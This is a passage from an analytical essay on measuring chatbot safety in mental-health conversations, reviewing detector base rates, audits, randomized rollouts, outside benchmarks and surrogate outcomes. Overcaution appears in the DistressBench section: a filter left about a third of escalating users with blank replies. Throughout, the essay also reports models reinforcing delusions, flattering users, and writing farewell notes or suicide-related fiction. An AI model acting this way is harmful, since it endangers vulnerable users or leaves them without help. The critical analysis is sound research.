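Dividing the live rates from Williams and colleagues by these prevalence estimates does not give a reliable baseline for how often the model fails when a user is at risk. For self-harm, GPT-5.4's 3.7 undesired responses per 100,000 replies, divided by 50 relevant messages per 100,000, gives about 7%. But the same calculation for emotional reliance gives 32.1 divided by 30, or 107%, which is impossible. The prevalence estimate counts messages in which the user seems attached, while the graders looked for replies that encourage dependence, which the model can write to anyone. The live rates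 and prevalence estimates also come from different months.

### When most flagged messages are false alarms

Suppose a company scans a million messages, of which 100 (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The detector finds 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages are real cases.

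If the company grades the replies to flagged messages, it will mostly be grading replies to people who show no signs of psychosis. Suppose the model gives an undesired response in 20% of the real cases, and the grader marks 1% of the replies to false alarms as undesired. The table compares this detector with one that makes a tenth as many false alarms:

| | Specificity of 99.99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
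|---|---|---|
| Real cases in the flagged pool | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Undesired responses, real cases | 18 | 18 |
| Undesired responses, false alarms | 1 | 10 |
| Reported failure rate | 10% | 2.6% |

A company that switched from the first detector to the second could report a 74% fall in undesired responses without changing the model. It might have a good reason to switch, since a looser detector normally finds more real cases, though the example ignores this for simplicity. Switching from the second detector to the first would make the same model look almost four times worse.

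The ten cases the detector misses are probably the least obvious, and the chatbot may overlook them too. If the chatbot fails in six of the ten, its true failure rate is 24% instead of 20%, and grading more of the flagged pool would not reveal the difference.

Clinicians can remove false alarms by reviewing a sample of the flagged messages. Missed cases are much harder to find, since in this example a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one. A company that changes its detector can at least run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and publish both failure rates.

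Williams and colleagues sample from all eligible conversations instead of a flagged pool and grade one reply in each, so a new detector cannot change the denominator. However, the rate goes up whenever more people in distress use the chatbot, even if it responds to each of them just as well. Very small grading errors also matter. If the grader wrongly failed two replies in every 100,000, those errors would account for more than half of GPT-5.4's rate on self-harm.

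Comparing flagged pools between companies would be even less reliable. For example, the classifier behind Anthropic's crisis banner also flags fiction about suicide, so a failure rate based on its flagged pool would include many conversations with people writing fiction.

### Slingshot's audit of 20,000 conversations

The most detailed public account of a check on real conversations comes from Slingshot AI, which examined its own mental-health chatbot, Ash. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier can show a banner with them. The researchers looked for conversations about suicide or self-injury in which neither safeguard worked.

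An LLM judge read each conversation four times. When it flagged a risk that the classifier had not detected, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
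| Of these, already detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Real cases, according to the clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Real cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The clinicians found no conversation about suicide risk that lacked crisis resources. All three failures involved self-injury. One user mentioned it with an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. Another promised Ash that they would reach out to someone, but Ash gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-injure had gone away. Some clinicians would probably have passed that conversation.

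The three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the 800 the judge flagged, or 3.75% of the 80 real cases the classifier missed. The first figure is low mainly because most conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-injury. The last overstates the failure rate of the whole product because it leaves out every conversation in which the classifier worked.

The September batch is also a real example of the detector problem. The researchers raised the threshold for December because the old one had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. At September's threshold, the failure rate among flagged conversations was 3 in 576, or 0.52%. December's threshold would have flagged only 258 of the same conversations, including all three failures, which more than doubles the rate to 1.16% even though Ash's replies are the same.

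The drop from three failures to none also does not show that Ash improved. If failures were equally likely in both months, all three would fall in September by chance one time in eight.

On test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave a harmful reply 0.4% of the time, and 10% of the time when the tester followed up with an innocent-sounding excuse. The 0.4% is close to the audit's rate among flagged conversations, but the 10% is far higher than any rate the audit could plausibly support. On two other test sets, Ash and the general-purpose models it was compared with all scored close to 100%. The tests looked for harmful content from the model alone, while the audit looked for missing crisis resources in the complete product.

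The audit's main weakness is that clinicians saw very few of the conversations that neither system had flagged. To look for missed cases, they reviewed a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. They found six about suicide or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. Using the rule of three, Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than 0.5% of all conversations.

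That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 1% of the conversations were relevant. A failure rate of 0.5% overall would mean that Ash failed in half of the relevant conversations. Six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% in those conversations.

However, detectors and chatbots do not always miss the same cases. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

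Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot check them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that people who share their data may differ from other users. The audit also counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared, however bad the rest of it was. Even so, the audit is much more informative than OpenAI's live figures from October, because Slingshot published enough counts for readers to calculate the failure rate in several ways and compare the results.

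### Before and after an update

OpenAI's October live-traffic figures appear to compare replies before and after an update. The old version of the default model dates from 15 August 2025, and OpenAI launched the new one on 3 October. In between, Raine's parents sued, the school year began in many countries, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. OpenAI also mentions reminders to take breaks and wider access to crisis hotlines. Any of these could have changed who talked to ChatGPT about their distress, or what they told it. For example, news coverage of the lawsuit might have led curious people to test ChatGPT with short, blunt messages about suicide. If the model handled these well, its failure rate would have fallen even without better replies to people in real distress.

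Rerouting can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model handles 1,000 sensitive conversations, of which 100 are difficult. It fails in 40 of the difficult ones and 10 of the others, so its failure rate is 5%. The company then sends the 100 difficult conversations to another model. The first model fails in 10 of the remaining 900, or 1.1%, which looks like a 78% improvement. Whether users are better off depends on how the other model handles the difficult conversations. A company should therefore report the failure rate for the whole product as well as for each model.

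Rates can also change a lot while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior week by week. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation did not come only from users.

Their results for emotional reliance show how hard it can be to find the cause of a change. Undesired responses rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The samples contained roughly 25 and 225 such replies, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Someone who saw only these rates would conclude that the new model encouraged dependence two and a half times as often.

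But the researchers had also replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 writing the final replies, the method behind OpenAI's harassment estimate, and there GPT-5.4's rate was only 10.6. The users may have changed between samples, since GPT-5.2's ran from mid-December through January and GPT-5.4's came from two weeks in March. Or the replay may have been unrealistic. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the replay system and the real product caused most of their largest errors. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right.

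Replaying is a good way to compare two models on the same conversations. But each conversation ends with the new reply, so the method cannot show how the user would have reacted. This is a serious gap for emotional reliance and delusions, which often build up over many exchanges.

### Random assignment

A company can avoid most of these problems by running the old and new models at the same time and assigning users to them at random. News events, holidays and user growth will then affect both groups about equally. To measure the effect of the model alone, the company also has to give both groups the same hotline features, parental controls and rerouting rules.

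An experiment should assign people to groups, rather than single conversations, because someone in distress may return many times and ChatGPT may retain what they said. Each person should stay in their original group for the analysis, even if the product later sends them to another model. Otherwise, the most difficult conversations could drop out of one group.

The choice of denominator matters here too. The detector will flag more conversations if a model asks users directly whether they are thinking of suicide, because their answers will be more explicit, and fewer if it ends conversations early. The failure rates among flagged conversations would then come from different kinds of conversations, despite the random assignment. The company can avoid this by counting undesired responses per person assigned to each group, or counting how many people received at least one.

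ChatGPT has enough traffic for much larger live tests than the ones OpenAI ran for GPT-5.1. Suppose the old model gives 5 undesired responses per 100,000 replies, about the live rate for self-harm. A test would need about a million replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in that rate, and about 4.4 million to have the same chance of detecting a 25% drop. The real numbers would be higher because replies to the same person are related, but still a small part of ChatGPT's weekly traffic.

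Random assignment keeps some people on a model that the company believes is less safe, but a staggered rollout reduces this drawback. The company might give the new model to a random 10% of users in the first week, half in the second and everyone in the third. In the first two weeks, the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. The order has to be random, because if paying subscribers or users in one country went first, differences between the groups could look like an effect of the model. The people who wait may not be worse off, because a new model sometimes does worse than the old one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on simulated self-harm tests.

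Three weeks is probably too short to detect slow changes such as growing dependence. A company could keep a small random group on the old model for longer, provided it decided in advance what results would make it stop. Random assignment does not correct grading errors, so clinicians would still need to check a sample of replies from both groups.

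## Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers cannot randomly assign ChatGPT's users to different models, but they can run their own tests on the models. If they find the same improvement using their own conversations and grading standards, the company's claim becomes much more credible. Several research teams published such tests in 2026, and they broadly agree that newer models reinforce delusions much less than GPT-4o did. Their results on suicide and self-harm depend more on what each team chose to measure.

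### Delusions and mania

In August 2026, Transluce published simulations covering 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Even the worst of the newest models did so 48% less often than the best of these older ones.

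This is strong evidence of progress, but it does not test the 65% fall that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania in October 2025, because that figure compares two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart.

LLM judges graded the conversations, as in most of the companies' own tests, but they used Transluce's categories instead of a company's. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts, from organizations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, to define the 14 behaviors it measured. It also published the transcripts, the descriptions of its simulated users and more than a million judge results, so anyone who distrusts the judges can regrade the conversations.

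Transluce used data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. According to Axios, the two companies scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. This probably brought the simulated messages closer to what people write. The 2% to 36% range is still not an estimate for live traffic, because Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users difficult.

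Researchers can also replay real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The histories come from the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, and most are about 20 messages long. The researchers gave each model a history up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so a model's replies never changed the conversation.

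An LLM judge checked the replies for 16 behaviors. In the original transcripts, it found delusion-related behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, 86.2% of the time. For GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, the figure was 15.6%. How large an improvement this is depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Delusion-related behavior | Relative reduction with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 82% |
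| GPT-4o, run again on the same histories | 50.3% | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, an older model | 32.3% | 52% |

GPT-4o appears to do 42% better than the original transcripts, although it wrote most of the replies in them. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had chosen histories that contained harmful replies. The difference is an example of regression to the mean, but differences between the test and the original product, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, may also have contributed. The 69% is therefore a fairer estimate than the 82%.

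Even the 69% may be too high, since most of the histories show GPT-4o failing, and nobody selected any for GPT-5.4's failures. The same bias could help explain why GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o. Or GPT-4o may really have been worse than its predecessor, in which case some of the later progress reversed that decline.

The improvement is also uneven across companies. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still showed delusion-related behavior about 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64% of the time. In earlier work, the judge's grades matched human annotators' grades 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. That is probably precise enough to separate 16% from 50%, but not to rank models with close scores.

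Tests with short chat histories may understate the problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusion-related behavior also became more common as the history grew. These results support OpenAI's decision to test long conversations, since a low failure rate in short ones may not hold for people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

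*“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the April 2026 study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, also examined the effect of conversation history. As Moore and colleagues describe it, the study used the history of a single simulated conversation to produce 200 test items, which the researchers coded by hand. The later *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits it with showing that accumulated context affects some models differently from others, but notes that it covered only five models and used a less controlled script. Coding by hand avoids the errors of an LLM judge. But the study used only one storyline, so it cannot show whether the same models would do equally well with a different delusion.

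### The app and the developer interface

Most outside researchers test models through the developer interface, which lets them use software to run thousands of conversations. Replies in the app can differ because of standing instructions, filters, memory and rerouting to other models.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured the difference between the ChatGPT app and the developer interface. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, running 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model through each route, 56 in total. A language model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracies, manic plans or grand theories. For the app, research assistants copied every message back and forth by hand.

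Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four protective behaviors, with a strength of 1 to 3 for each instance. The table shows the average total per reply:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
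| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the app, GPT-5 scored 69% lower than GPT-4o on harmful behaviors, which is independent evidence of a large improvement in the product people use. The evidence for more helpful behavior is much weaker. The protective score rose from 2.39 to 3.22, but with only 14 conversations per condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

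GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often in the app as through the developer interface, possibly because the app sent some conversations to a safer model. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, with fewer protective replies in the app, though this could be due to chance. A researcher who used only the developer interface would have reported that harmful behavior fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, instead of 69%.

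Averages also hid a difference in timing. In the app, the two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is probably safer, since a user who is still escalating after 15 turns needs help more than one who has just started.

The grades are rough. The graders were undergraduates, not clinicians, and the correlation between their scores for individual behaviors was only 0.41. They agreed well on referrals to help (a kappa of 0.73) but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.13). The main results were the same whichever of them did the grading, and also when GPT-5 did it.

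Transluce compared the two interfaces with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This is consistent with the Princeton results for GPT-5. The large gap for GPT-4o may have been specific to that model or to ChatGPT in late 2025.

But the gap between the app and the developer interface affects Transluce's baseline. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because the model was no longer available in ChatGPT, and it warns that older models may have behaved differently in the apps. In the Princeton audit, GPT-4o's score for reinforcing delusions was 46% lower in the app. If the same were true in Transluce's conversations, GPT-4o would have reinforced delusions or mania in about 40% of them, instead of 69% to 82%. This is only a rough guess, because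 the two studies measure different things. Compared with that baseline, a rate of 2% for a new model would still be a large improvement, but a rate of 36% would be a very small one.

### Models that change without notice

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 had changed between tests. They tested it through a developer endpoint (the address a program uses to reach a model) that OpenAI describes as pointing to the version currently in ChatGPT. Sam Paech, a co-author of the study, had tested the same endpoint in mid-August 2025 for Spiral-Bench, a public test of how chatbots respond to delusional users. On the same 14 opening messages, the August version showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. By early October, that ratio had roughly reversed.

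An LLM judge produced both of these ratios. The research assistants' grades for October give a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to 1 in favor of protective behavior. The reversal is still too large to dismiss. A change in the testing method is unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o's results were about the same in August and October.

The dates also fit OpenAI's account. OpenAI compared its August model with one it launched on 3 October, and the endpoint was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT. If the October tests reached the new model, this is the closest thing to an outside test of OpenAI's claim about psychosis and mania, and it supports the claim. It covers only 14 conversations, several about conspiracies or scientific theories, so it cannot confirm a figure such as 65%.

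This comparison was possible only because Paech had tested the August version before it was replaced. By the time OpenAI announced the improvement on 27 October, the endpoint already led to a newer model. Similarly, *DistressBench* could not run a follow-up experiment on three of the models it had tested because their endpoints no longer existed.

A dated test result remains valid evidence about the version that the researchers tested, and repeated tests can reveal a change that the company did not mention. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change completely under the same name. Still, a result from August is weak evidence about the chatbot in October, even if its name is the same. Companies could help by giving every version a dated name, announcing when the app switches to a new one, and keeping the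 old one available to researchers for some months.

### Avoiding harm and giving help

Outside tests for openly harmful replies give the clearest support to the companies' claims about suicide. Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they helped connect users with human support significantly more often. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o facilitated self-harm or violence in 6.7% of cases when researchers reran it, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm 63% of the time, compared with 25% in the original transcripts.

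Many of the remaining failures occur when the user asks for help with a task. For example, recent models will continue creative writing even when the details suggest it is about the user's own suicide. Transluce calls this a gray area. Refusing would be wrong if the user were a novelist, so graders have to decide how obvious the user's distress must be before the model should stop.

Axios reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note they requested. Older models were more likely to write the note without any such advice, so this is progress, but the measured improvement depends on whether the grader counts the advice or the note. Suppose 100 simulated users ask for a farewell note. The old model writes it for 80 of them and mentions a crisis line to 20. The new model writes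 it for 60 and mentions a crisis line to 90. The share of users who are not told about a crisis line falls from 80% to 10%, a relative reduction of 88%. The share who get the note falls from 80% to 60%, a relative reduction of 25%.

DistressBench shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. Three LLM judges then checked each model's final reply against criteria for that conversation, which fall into seven groups:

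| What the criteria require | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to reduce the distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

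A typical model meets 94.5% of the criteria on harmful content but less than half of those on de-escalation, so a company could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. OpenAI's system cards report the share of messages that violate no safety policy, which is closer to the harmful-content measure. A high score in the system cards is therefore little evidence of whether ChatGPT calms people down or finds them the right help.

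DistressBench found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that clinicians had asked for. In 94.5% of the 200 such conversations that the researchers examined, however, the model still offered some route to human help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person. If the sample is typical, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. The other failures were mostly incomplete or generic advice.

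It is also unclear how well the overall score reflects the quality of a reply. Clinicians rated whether they would send some of the replies to a user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, not much more than the 58.2% met by those they would not send. The clinicians also hardly agreed with each other on which replies to send. Longer replies scored higher, perhaps because they had more chances to meet each criterion. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. Still, a company could probably raise its score by making replies longer, even if a person in crisis would not read them.

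DistressBench mostly compares current models with each other, so it provides little evidence of whether they have improved. It does include two successive versions of one Anthropic model, but comparing their overall scores is misleading. Claude Fable 5 scored 69.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%, but Fable 5 returned a blank reply, which counts as zero, 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, the score fell from 74.9% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave users an answer more often, which is a real benefit, but its answers were slightly worse.

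The blank responses probably came from a filter, though the researchers could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. The filter seemed to react to agitation more than to danger. It left 34% of conversations with an escalating user unanswered, but less than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that treats every refusal as safe would have passed all the blank responses. This is another result that may apply only to the developer interface and not to the Claude app.

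### Trade-offs between kinds of harm

A model can improve on one kind of harm and get worse on another. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such trade-offs with a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky action. They ran three conversations for each of the 30 combinations with each of nine models, 810 in total. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

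The results mostly support the claim that models are improving. Newer models were significantly safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behavior and Grok 4 the highest. Risk tended to build up over the conversation, faster with psychosis and mania than with the other conditions.

The evidence for trade-offs is less convincing. The researchers used a statistical method that finds the main patterns in the 13 scores. The largest pattern, which explained 62% of the variation, ran from good conversations to bad ones, so a conversation that was worse in one respect was usually worse in others. A second pattern, which explained 8.5%, separated conversations that encouraged dependence or avoidance from those that showed stigma or supported harm to other people.

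Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse. That is plausible, but they did not test it by fixing one problem and measuring the rest. DelusionEval provides a clearer example, in which the small model Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusion-related behavior, at about 13%, but discouraged self-harm or violence only 5% of the time. A company could make this model look very safe by reporting only the first figure.

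The study appeared in Nature Medicine on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The journal also published a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, which shows how the evidence changed before publication. One reviewer objected that language models had both played the users and graded the replies, with too little checking by people. The preprint had relied on one psychiatrist, who was also an author.

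In response, the researchers recruited 27 clinicians, who gave 491 ratings without knowing which model they were rating. The clinicians found the simulated users fairly realistic, rating them 4.14 out of 5 on average. Their safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the LLM judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very close. This is enough to support averages over many conversations, provided the judge's errors do not favor particular models.

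The results may favor Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulated users and was one of the models tested, and another Claude model was the main judge. A second reviewer noticed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them. The two judges' scores had a 0.9 correlation, but scores can correlate highly even if one judge is consistently more generous to a particular model.

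Still, favoritism is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 518 of the 810 conversations, the conversation continued after the chatbot wrote a message that scored at least 7 for concern. Only two of those 518 were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part in 90 conversations overall.

The second reviewer also questioned the study's central idea, that the chatbot and the user make each other worse, since risk could also rise over time if the chatbot deteriorated regardless of what the user wrote. The researchers went back to the conversations with a concerning message and changed one message at a time. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. When they replaced the chatbot's message with a safer one, its next reply scored 0.68 points lower on the 10-point scale, and the reply four turns after that scored 0.42 points lower. The chatbot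 does respond to what the user writes, but one safer reply had only a modest effect on the rest of the conversation. The effect on real users remains unknown, because the simulated users were instructed to keep pushing.

Some of the reviewers' concerns are harder to fix. The conversations lasted at most 10 turns, while some people in the best-known cases exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. All the tests used the developer interface. One of the lead researchers works at Microsoft AI, which competes with the developers of the nine models, and the study includes no Microsoft model.

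### What a few alarming replies can show

Journalists and advocacy groups usually run much smaller tests, such as one The Guardian published in November 2025. That month, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers as "unacceptable" after tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It said the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but called them "fundamentally unsafe" for the full range of conditions that affect young people, including anxiety and depression.

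This does not contradict OpenAI's figures, which cover only three areas. A chatbot can get much better at responding to suicidal crises and still respond badly to months of ordinary anxiety.

Readers can estimate a chatbot's failure rate from a few bad replies only if they know how many conversations the testers tried. Suppose the testers report three alarming conversations. If they held 30 and reported the results of all 30, the failure rate for conversations of that kind is probably between 2% and 27%. If they kept trying until they had three alarming conversations, and do not say how many attempts that took, readers can conclude only that such failures happen. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

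Even a complete count of failures can make a chatbot look less reliable than it is. OpenAI claimed over 95% reliability in challenging long conversations. A chatbot with exactly 95% reliability would fail at least three times in 30 conversations about 19% of the time, so three failures would not refute the claim. It would fail ten or more times only about once in a million such tests, so ten failures would refute the claim unless the testers' conversations were harder than OpenAI's.

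A small test can also provide good evidence of improvement if the change is large. Suppose a newspaper writes ten scripts with a psychologist before seeing any replies, and runs each on the old and the new model. The old model fails eight, and the new model fails only one of those eight. If the two models were equally safe, a difference this lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time. The newspaper would have good reason to believe that the new model handles conversations like these better, though it could not say whether the failure rate among real users had fallen by 65% or 80%. It would need to run the scripts on the old model before the company withdraws it.

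## Whether better replies mean better outcomes for users

Company tests and outside tests both grade what chatbots write. Even a perfectly measured fall in undesired responses would not show that fewer users attempt suicide, lose their jobs or end up in hospital. The grade is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of what happens to users. In medicine, some treatments have improved a surrogate outcome while increasing deaths.

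### The drugs that corrected heart rhythm

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and they are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. To test that expectation, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first gave patients one of three drugs and used a heart monitor to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 75% of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

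The treatment had appeared successful on the heart monitor in every patient who entered the trial, but the researchers stopped two of the drugs early because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Other surrogates have predicted outcomes well. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a pooled analysis of 123 trials of blood-pressure drugs, with 613,815 participants. Larger falls in blood pressure brought proportionally larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Surrogates in cancer research have a mixed record. In one review, effects on 52% of the surrogates correlated poorly with effects on survival, and only 23% correlated well.

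A surrogate may also predict outcomes for one treatment or group of patients but not for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors overlooked such differences when they applied the arrhythmia trial's result to heart conditions it had not studied. Likewise, evidence that good grades predict good outcomes for a purpose-built therapy app would not show whether they do for ChatGPT.

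### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, sets them out as four conditions, which the table applies to chatbots:

| Condition | For a chatbot update | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment improves the surrogate | The new model gives fewer undesired responses | Strong for delusions, mixed for self-harm |
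| The treatment improves the true outcome | Users of the new model come to less harm | Not tested in the studies below |
| The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated | Users who get more undesired responses come to more harm | Reports from people who were harmed, with no comparison group |
| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | If two users' replies get the same grades, it makes no difference which model wrote them | Not tested in the studies below |

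Even if undesired responses predict harm, they may not cause it. People in a deeper crisis would attempt suicide more often even if the responses had no effect on them, and they probably also have longer and more difficult conversations, which would lead to more undesired responses.

The last condition is the most demanding. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, expresses it as

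λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the risk of the event at time t, S is the surrogate up to that time and Z is the treatment. Once we know how a user's replies were graded, knowing which model wrote them should tell us nothing more about that user's risk.

Better replies could easily fail to improve outcomes for users. Suppose 20% of at-risk users get an undesired response from the old model. Of these, 4% later attempt suicide, compared with 1.5% of the other users, which makes 2% overall. The new model gives an undesired response to only 5% of users. If the grades captured everything that matters, attempts would fall to about 1.6%. But suppose the new model also ends difficult conversations sooner, which graders accept, and the rate among users who get only acceptable replies rises to 2%. Attempts would then rise to 2.1% overall, even though undesired responses fell by 75% and users who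 got them were still more likely to attempt suicide than those who didn't.

Grades could also miss effects that build up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe.

Few surrogates in medicine would pass Prentice's test either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and Manyara and colleagues consider it of limited practical use. When researchers apply the last condition as a significance test, a surrogate can also pass because the study is too small to detect any remaining effect.

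A more practical method compares many randomized trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the true outcome. It can also estimate the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would reliably predict a benefit. Chatbot companies are well placed to do this because they release several models a year and could treat each randomized rollout as a trial. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether a 65% fall in undesired responses is large enough to prevent any harm.

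### From the referral to the help

Many grading standards reward a reply for pointing the user to a crisis line. The referral does good only if the user contacts the line, someone answers, and the conversation helps.

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, tested whether people act on such referrals. For two weeks, 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered six short surveys a day on their phones. When someone reported suicidal intent, a tool with prewritten messages offered crisis resources and tried to address their doubts about using them. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons for not using one were that it wouldn't help, that they wanted to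 handle things alone, and that it would take too much time or effort.

A grader who checked only for a referral would have passed all 221 messages. But the tool appeared whenever someone rated their intent above 1 out of 10, so many of these people may not have been in acute danger. The result also covers only 36 people, so it is consistent with up to about 8% of such users contacting a service.

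Coppersmith and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from a large trial, in which a similar intervention was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports a randomized trial with 772 people in the main analysis, about a third of whom followed a direct link to a helpline. Messages designed to encourage them made no detectable difference, with 33.1% using the link in the intervention group and 35.7% in the control group. An easy link may therefore help more than persuasive wording, although people who open a link don't necessarily go on to talk to someone.

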